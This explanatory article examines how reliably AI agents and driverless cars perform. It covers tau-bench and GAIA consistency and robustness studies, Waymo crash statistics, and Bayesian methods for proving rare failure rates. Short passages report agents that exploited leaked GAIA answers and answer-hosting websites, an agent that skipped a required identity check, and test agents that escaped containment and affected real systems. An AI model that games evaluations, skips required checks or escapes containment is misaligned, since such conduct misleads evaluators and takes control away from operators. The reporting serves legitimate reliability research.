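In tau-bench, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, a language model plays a customer who contacts a shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records with software tools, and has to follow a written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

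A run succeeds if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, in this example the two amounts. This check is fast and needs no human judgement, but Yao and colleagues point out that it misses some violations, such as processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeding in 61.2% of retail runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on retail, the average chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was below 25%. If all retail tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs and traced four to faulty instructions for the simulated customer. In more than half of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong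 detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter it took the wrong kind of action, and in most of the rest it left part of the request undone.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Steel.dev's *tau bench* leaderboard listed a best score of 88.2% in April 2026, for Step-3.5-Flash. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* page listed Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026, with 91.9%. These sites collect results from different set-ups. On Steel.dev, for example, some scores come from tests in which GPT-5.2 played the customer instead of the original GPT-4, so they are not strictly comparable with those from 2024. The scores on both sites are also averages, and an average accuracy of 91.9% is compatible with any pass^8 from 51% to 92%.

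Like the older question sets, tau-bench contained faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues, which found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of the university's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, describes the errors. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would fail those tasks on every attempt. Some tasks involved dates that had already passed. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page reports that the team removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

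### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they tested how the models handled faults and changes to the task.

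| Dimension | What Rabanser and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost similar amounts |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

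Their overall reliability index is the average of the first three dimensions. They leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe violations. The index is not the probability that an agent works without failure. It doesn't directly include accuracy, and the consistency of outcomes across repeated runs makes up only a ninth of it.

The formula for outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[\left(2\,\frac{c}{n}-1\right)^2\right]$$

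where $c$ is again the number of successes in $n$ runs of a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. System A would score a perfect 1 and System B about 0.85. A user who needs every invoice processed would get no benefit from A's higher score.

This calculation was wrong in an early version of the study. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, explains that the original formula compared two incompatible estimates of variance. It gave a negative number for any task with mixed results, which the program then replaced with zero. In *AI as Normal Technology's New Paper*, a summary of that version, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, range from 55% to 87%.

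The old scores are still useful because the faulty formula gives exactly the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result, whether success or failure. In Princeton HAL's airline results from March 2026, one agent succeeded in 83.1% of its 130 runs, and all five runs had the same result on 20 of the 26 tasks. Another agent succeeded in 78.5% of its runs, but all five had the same result on only 13 tasks. These totals mean the first agent succeeded all five times on between 17 and 20 tasks, and the second on between 10 and 13. So pass^5 was at least 65% for the first agent and at most 50% for the second, although their accuracies differed by less than five percentage points.

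### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy has risen steadily. They found moderate gains in reliability on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton HAL, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable on GAIA. Results also depend on the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 62.8% and an index of 0.79 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the other. By late November 2026, the tracker listed no models released after May, so it doesn't show whether the pattern has continued.

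Part of the gap comes from the way the index works. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the index only ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with 16.7% accuracy gets 0.69 partly because it fails so regularly that its outcome consistency is 0.80, and this high starting point leaves the index little room to rise. The same effect may help explain why smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but a small model can also score well by failing the same tasks every time.

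The evidence of inconsistent outcomes is more direct. The three most accurate agents on the tracker, all at 79% or 80%, have outcome consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87. With five runs per task, these scores mean that between 14% and 30% of tasks had both successes and failures. The agents can evidently do those tasks but don't do them reliably.

The Princeton team also had to repair its test environment before the final version, partly because agents could find the GAIA answers. A file they could open contained the answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The team closed all three routes. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. In repeated runs, this fault would look like a consistent weakness of the agent, so testers should inspect tasks that always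 fail before blaming the model.

### Faults, new formats and rewordings

Repeating a task under identical conditions doesn't show how an agent performs under different ones, so Rabanser and colleagues also varied the conditions. In one test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. They divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them and capped the result at 1. Most agents scored close to 1, and the lowest score on the tracker is 0.81.

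The test makes 20% of calls faulty, but the agent gets an error on only about 2% of its calls. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and only then does the agent get an error. An agent that makes ten calls in a run would therefore get no errors in about four runs out of five.

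The ratio is also insensitive to changes that matter for routine work. If faults raise an agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, it fails ten times as often, but it still scores 0.99 because its accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99%. A ratio of failure rates would show the change clearly.

A second test changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Again, most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The median agent on the tracker kept 87% of its accuracy, and individual agents kept between 76% and 96%. Several models lost more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a reworded airline request still leads to the same few valid actions, while a slightly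 different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search.

Some of these losses may come from rewordings that changed the task. In one published example, a customer's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me---three total", which leaves it unclear whether the airline should check them. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but it shows why someone has to review the new versions. Otherwise the test counts an ambiguous instruction as an agent's failure, as happened with the irrelevant details added to GSM8K questions.

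Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, tried a wider range of changes on two agents, one built on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi K2. They used 500 software repairs, 64 data-processing tasks and 500 tasks that require calling a function correctly, and ran every version three times. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of runs with the same outcome. It was about 0.75 to 0.90 when they reworded the prompts, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text.

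These numbers look better than Princeton's partly because the scale is different. If a task succeeds with probability $p$, two runs agree with probability $A = p^2+(1-p)^2$, while outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2 = 2A-1$. Agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 therefore corresponds to an outcome consistency of 0.50 to 0.80.

Changes to the working environment had larger effects. When the Kimi K2 agent had to fetch the description of each software problem from a simulated issue tracker, its accuracy was 25%. When the function tasks used XML, a format for structured data, instead of the more common JSON, it succeeded in 0.1% of runs. It wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, although the same function calls worked in JSON.

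The XML failure is like System A's trouble with foreign currency. A tester could have repeated the JSON tasks thousands of times without discovering it. The agent's agreement score for this change was 0.345, which was low only because the comparison included runs on the original tasks. Nearly all the XML runs failed, so they would have agreed almost perfectly if compared only with one another.

Raj and colleagues also propose a statistical test of consistency. Its null hypothesis is that an agent's runs always agree, so a single disagreement is enough to refute it. If the runs never disagree, the estimated variance is zero and the test statistic is zero divided by zero. They report statistically significant results at every strength of rewording they tried, but this only confirms that the agent wasn't perfectly consistent. A user is more likely to want evidence that runs disagree on fewer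 than, for example, 1 task in 1,000. The test would then need a tolerable rate of disagreement as its null hypothesis, as the zero-failure rule has for $p$.

### Different routes to the same result

Rabanser and colleagues also found that an agent tends to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Raj and colleagues found the same pattern. With the simulated issue tracker, GPT-5-mini scored 0.97 for the mix of actions and 0.58 for their order.

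Varying the approach from run to run may be harmless if the answer is right. Two programmers can repair the same bug in different ways, and an agent that can change its approach may cope better when something goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful and suggest that users who value it leave this measure out. They defend the measure for settings where somebody has to audit the agent's work, because a fixed procedure is easier to check.

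Raj and colleagues also examined when the runs diverge, by recalculating the similarity with more weight on later steps. For GPT-5-mini on the software repairs, it rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so the runs differed mostly at the start, while the model was still gathering information. For Kimi K2 on the data tasks, it fell from 0.43 to 0.36, so the runs differed more towards the end. Raj and colleagues consider late differences more worrying, which is plausible, but the similarity scores don't show whether those differences caused failures.

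An agent can also reach the right result by a wrong route. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already knows the booking reference. The database ends up in the right state, so tau-bench would record a success. If the operator counts skipping the check as a failure, this run is a failure whether the agent does it once or every time. Comparing routes across runs is a poor way to find such cases, since an agent that always skips the check would be perfectly consistent.

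To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule. The share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% to 99% on the tracker. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common problem on tau-bench. Newer models broke fewer rules. But GPT-4o can miss violations or report false ones, so its verdicts can't support a claim about rare violations until someone measures its error rate.

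### Whether agents know when they have failed

Inconsistent results would do less harm if an agent could flag its own failures, because an office, for example, could then send doubtful invoices to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, and used the ratings to measure two things.

Calibration is good if tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75. For most models, setting aside the lowest-confidence runs on the airline tasks was hardly better than setting aside runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did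 modestly better.

An agent that states 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of them, but the clerk would still have to check everything. Discrimination, or how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, matters more here and has improved less. These results come from asking the agent how confident it is. A separate program that checks the output, such as one that adds up the lines of an invoice, might identify failures better.

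### Short and easy tasks

GAIA has three difficulty levels, so the easier tasks can be examined separately. Level 1 tasks take one or two steps and few tools, while level 3 tasks take six or more steps. As expected, Rabanser and colleagues found lower accuracy on harder tasks. Outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. A rise isn't necessarily an improvement, because an agent that fails a hard task every time counts as consistent. On easy tasks, where most runs succeed, inconsistency means occasional failures that a user may not expect.

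Robustness to tool faults and changed data formats showed no clear relationship with task difficulty. Agents that handled these problems badly on hard tasks tended to handle them badly on easy ones too, so users can't assume that a simple task is safe from changes in the surrounding software. But GAIA's easier tasks are only a rough substitute for routine work. People typically get just over 90% of GAIA right overall, so an office would hardly consider most of these questions routine.

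Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, provide evidence on tasks that are short for people. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need. The short ones take up to five minutes and include fixing a single function, looking up a few facts about a well-known organization and converting a table from one file format to another. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. These are the success rates of the four best models with the simpler harness:

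| Model | Up to 5 minutes | More than 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |

The best models failed five-minute tasks 5% to 7% of the time. The average success rate for all ten models fell from 76% on the short tasks to 52% on the longest. On a score that gives credit for partly completed tasks, the ten models averaged 0.90 on short software tasks but 0.74 on short document tasks, which are closer to ordinary office work.

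Khanal and colleagues define pass^k but report average success rates instead, so the study shows less about repeated runs than its design would allow. The percentages above all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 99, as if each task had only one result. Another of their tables gives GLM-4.5 Air 91% on short tasks instead of 94.9%. If 91% is the average over all runs, the model's pass^3 could be anywhere from 75% to 91%.

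They also compare how much success varies on longer and shorter tasks. For the four best models, the variance was about 2.4 to 2.6 times as large on the longer half. They conclude that a high ratio is a sign of capability and advise users to prefer models that have both a high ratio and a high success rate. But a high ratio is no reason to prefer a model, because most of it follows from the success rates alone. If a share $a$ of results are successes, their variance is $a(1-a)$. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the shorter half and 83.2% of the longer half, which implies a ratio of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. The ratio also doesn't measure how unpredictable an agent is from run to run, because they calculate variance between tasks rather than between runs of the same task.

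The second harness let agents write notes to themselves and added those notes to every later prompt. This helped none of the ten models on the longer half of the tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space that the agents needed for the task.

Khanal and colleagues' trial run also showed how missing results can distort a comparison. Three free services reached their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Two other models were unavailable throughout. The researchers excluded the runs that had hit the limits and replaced all five models for the main study. These choices make sense for comparing models, but a user would count an unanswered request as a failure.

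### The effect of temperature

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, while Khanal and colleagues used 0.7. In the original tau-bench tests, the temperature was zero for the agent and 1 for the simulated customer, so the runs differed mainly because the customer said different things.

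Rabanser and colleagues ran nine of the 15 models at temperature zero, which is a limitation because few people use agents that way. They acknowledge that an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, and that their results may then overestimate its reliability. But outcomes varied even with most of the randomness removed, which makes their main finding stronger. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding errors, which depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The other six models are reasoning models, which don't let users set the temperature and ran at their providers' defaults.

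A test should use the same sampling temperature the operator will use, because changing it to make results repeatable also changes the system being measured.

### Failure rates below 1%

None of these benchmarks could show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 routine tasks. If an agent completed all five runs of all 26 airline tasks, and the 130 runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3% at 95% confidence. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 27% chance of passing all 130. But runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so they provide less information than the same number of separate tasks. If the runs of each task always agreed, there would be only 26 independent results, and the bound would rise to 10.9%. For GAIA, the corresponding bounds are 0.4% if all 825 runs are independent and 1.8% if only the 165 tasks are.

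The agents fail so often on these tasks that the bounds hardly matter. Five runs per task are enough to show that an agent with an accuracy of 80% is inconsistent. They are much less useful for an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs, because it would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 airline runs and appearing perfect.

A larger test of the same kind would not cost much to run. In 2024, a retail conversation in tau-bench cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. At those prices, the 2,995 conversations needed for a target of 1 failure in 1,000 would cost about $1,800. Writing 2,995 different tasks, each with exactly one correct outcome, would be harder. Yao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, ran an agent on them and revised the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. The later review still found errors in almost half of the airline tasks.

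## Failure records from systems in use

A system in daily use gets thousands of new tasks from its operational profile, and nobody has to invent them. Records of this use can cover far more tasks than any benchmark. But calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many tasks the system was given and how many it failed. Public records often omit the total number of tasks, and many failures go unnoticed because nobody checks the result.

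Driverless cars are the best-documented case. Crashes are hard to overlook, and US companies must report them to the federal government. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver, so each mile can be counted as one demand.

### The miles needed to show a fatality rate

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If nobody dies during the test, the zero-failure formula gives

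$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles.

Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers will probably have a fatal crash at some point, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a rate and to show an improvement. The human rates per 100 million miles are in brackets, and all results are for 95% confidence:

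| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

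The mileage in the middle row depends on the number of failures, because a count of $x$ failures has a margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. With the mileage in the bottom row, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have an 80% chance of passing the test. With only 5 billion miles, it would have a 50% chance. A fleet that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

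Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show before release that driverless cars cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers. Their conclusion applies to a fleet of 100 test cars and a modest improvement in safety. A service with paying passengers can collect miles much faster, and a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than a small one.

### Waymo's record by severity

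Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
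|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

This is far more evidence on injuries than the RAND calculation requires. Three serious crashes are too few to estimate their rate precisely, but the upper 95% bound is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

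Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the table doesn't show how many of the three crashes were fatal. Even if none were fatal, 271 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. With one fatal crash the bound would be 1.7, and with three it would be 2.9. Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers, since they have so few serious crashes, but that is an extrapolation from less severe crashes to fatal ones.

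Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

These comparisons also depend on the human benchmark. Waymo reports every contact that causes damage or injury, but human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the difference would still be about 74%. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

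Whether a rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles can matter more than either correction. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Operators of driverless fleets usually count their own cars' crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 per 100 million miles matches the rate for crashes, so a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would seem much worse when compared with it.

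The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently analysed earlier data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. For the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars and kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting all 736 would have made the number of failures more than four times as high.

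### A good average and a weak class

Waymo's advantage varies widely with the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of all its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver rear-ended a Waymo car.

Crash statistics don't include every failure. For example, they would leave out a driverless car that entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction and stopped there without hitting anything.

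This failure wouldn't change any number in the table above unless it caused a crash. The human benchmark also covers only surface streets, so the comparison provides no evidence about freeways. Closures are such a small part of driving that a car could mishandle most of them and still have an excellent average.

Road closures also show why failures in a fleet may not be independent. When a thousand human drivers come to a closure, each decides separately, and perhaps a few get it wrong. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, in which case a thousand encounters provide little more information than one.

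If the company responded by keeping its cars off freeways, the operational profile would change, and no one could tell from the driverless record whether its engineers had solved the problem. Waymo uses its crash record as a check after the fact and a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

### Disengagements

California requires companies that test automated cars with a human driver on board to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so a trend should show up sooner.

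Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They used each company's monthly mileage as its exposure, meaning the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. They assumed that the number of disengagements in a month varies around the mileage multiplied by a rate, which rises or falls by a constant percentage per month. These are their results, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors:

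| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, because its cars drove the farthest. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but seven times as many per mile.

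The intervals allow for disengagements coming in clusters. The usual Poisson model assumes that events happen independently, so the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice that variance, perhaps because the routes or the fleet changed. Under the Poisson model, Waymo's downward trend was 1.9 standard errors from zero, close to the usual threshold for significance. Allowing for the extra variation increased the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016, which left the trend 1.3 standard errors from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have continued monitoring instead of reporting progress.

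A significant trend wouldn't prove that the cars were getting safer either. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that a disengagement depends on the human driver as well as the car. A nervous driver can take over when there is no danger, and a distracted one can miss a danger that, by luck, causes no harm. As the car improves, the driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall faster than dangerous situations do. A company judged by its disengagement rate also has a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

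Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but advise against using them for safety decisions, because the latest update may have made the car worse and the models can't reflect that until failures occur.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation leaves out what a company knows about its car before the road test. A company would have some reason to think its car was safe before putting it on the road, and Bayesian inference can include such reasons in the prior. But an assessor who picks a convenient mathematical curve for the prior also adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when failures are rare or absent.

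Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim.

In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor considers the claim that a self-driving car's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, $1.09\times10^{-8}$ per mile. The engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, $1.09\times10^{-10}$. Based on design reviews, simulation and experience with similar systems, the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, but has no view on how the remaining 10% of the probability is distributed.

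The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the engineers' goal, the highest rate that still meets it. This gives a safe car the lowest possible chance of a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car has the best chance of passing the test by luck. The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary car designs:

| | Designs that meet the goal | Designs just worse than human drivers |
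|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality | 99.3% | 47% |
| Designs still without a fatality | 893 | 47 |

Of the 940 designs with a clean record, 893 meet the goal, which is 95%. So the assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. In general, with prior confidence $\theta$ in a goal $\varepsilon$, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ after $n$ failure-free miles is

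$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

An assessor who starts with 10% confidence that the car meets the engineers' goal needs 476 million miles. One who starts with about 50% needs close to RAND's 275 million. However long the car drives without a fatality, the method never supports a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the assessor hasn't stated any belief about lower rates.

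A single fatality changes the result substantially. After a fatality, the least favourable prior is one in which cars that meet the goal are so safe that a fatality would be almost impossible, so the fatality is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. Zhao and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that no car can have a rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. With that limit, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles in total to support the same claim after one fatality, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. If the limit were $10^{-12}$, the conservative figure would fall to about 920 million, so the assessor has to justify the choice of limit too.

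The same method can transfer evidence from one version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is much higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor now relies on a weak belief about the update instead of a strong one about the design.

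An assessor can't reuse a least favourable prior for a different claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that's worst for an upper bound gives too optimistic an estimate of the average failure rate, and vice versa. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the least favourable prior for the chance that a system will handle its next $m$ demands without failing, using the probabilities that an assessor gives to several ranges of $p$.

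By the same formula, an assessor who is 90% confident that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks needs about 830 failure-free tasks, instead of 2,995, to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The 90% is hard to justify. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. An office could similarly use a short program that blocks payments above a limit. That would justify strong prior confidence that the agent won't make large overpayments, but not that it will read invoices correctly. In a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a member of the group acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

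### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Field records often contain less detail than an assessor would like. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a program that monitors a driverless car and decides whether to intervene. The program can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed log shows which of these happened, while a coarse one records only that the program failed.

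The detail missing from the coarse log makes no difference until the first failure, but after that it can matter a great deal. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. An assessor with the coarse log needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain confidence, while one with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion. No real monitor has a log this long, but the example shows how optimistic a conclusion from a coarse log can be, even with a method designed to be conservative.

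The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of error. If the log shows a false alarm, the least favourable prior is one under which good monitors hardly ever raise false alarms, so this monitor is probably a bad one. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never raise them, no number of later successes restores any confidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with a coarse log repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types and use the lowest confidence.

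Even a detailed log may not show whether a decision was right. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these reconstructions are correct.

They also examine what happens if the assessor isn't sure that failures are independent. Confidence at first grows with the length of the failure-free record, but eventually it falls and approaches zero, because a system with a high failure rate could have a very long clean record if it happened to stay in easy conditions. The fall to zero is an extreme result of always assuming the worst, but the concern is reasonable. Before relying on a year of clean logs, an assessor should check whether they cover any difficult conditions.

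### Incidents without a denominator

Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data. Nobody outside the company can convert this into a crash rate, because Cruise didn't publish its mileage.

The same problem affects public reports about language models. The incidents that Pan and colleagues cite include a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court. They also include Air Canada's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In several cybersecurity tests, agents escaped their containment and affected real systems.

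Such cases help identify causes. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: a component, the agent's cycle of planning and acting, conduct that exceeds the agent's authority, and the way several agents and their supervisors work together. They place the consulting report and the chatbot at the component level, where remedies include checking sources. The cybersecurity tests involved all four levels, since the agents found a way out, kept going, and affected real systems under weak oversight. A better model alone might not have been enough to prevent this.

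A list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen. One known wrong answer would be a failure rate of 0.1% if the chatbot had answered 1,000 questions, and 0.00001% if it had answered ten million. The true rate could be much higher, because most wrong answers never become public. The Air Canada case became public because it went before a tribunal. Most people who get a wrong answer about a fare probably don't bring a claim, and some never find out the answer was wrong.

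Trends in incident counts are just as hard to interpret. If people use agents ten times as much and the failure rate halves, there will be five times as many failures. A new reporting system or more press interest can also raise the count. For these reasons, Pan and colleagues see a registry of agent incidents as a way to look up similar cases, not to estimate rates.

### Failure rates from an agent's own logs

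A company that operates an agent usually knows how many tasks the agent has handled, because its software logs them. The company is much less likely to know how many went wrong, because failures don't always leave visible damage as car crashes do. An invoice booked to the wrong account, for example, may look like any other.

Suppose an agent processes 100,000 invoices in a year and customers report errors in 40, which suggests a failure rate of 0.04%. To look for unreported errors, the company has a clerk check 300 of the other invoices, chosen at random. If the clerk finds no errors, the error rate among the other invoices could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 1,000 undetected errors, 25 times the number reported. Checking 3,000 invoices without finding an error would lower this upper limit to about 100 errors.

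So the number of checked tasks limits how tight the bound can be, much as in a test before release. The other 97,000 logged tasks contribute very little to the bound. But the field sample has a major advantage over a benchmark because it consists of invoices the company actually receives.

Some companies have a person approve each of the agent's actions. Rejections then resemble disengagements and have the same drawbacks. A careful clerk rejects more than a tired one, and a clerk who has approved 500 correct invoices in a row may stop reading them closely. IIHS mentions the same problem with partly automated cars, where monotonous supervision reduces the driver's attention.

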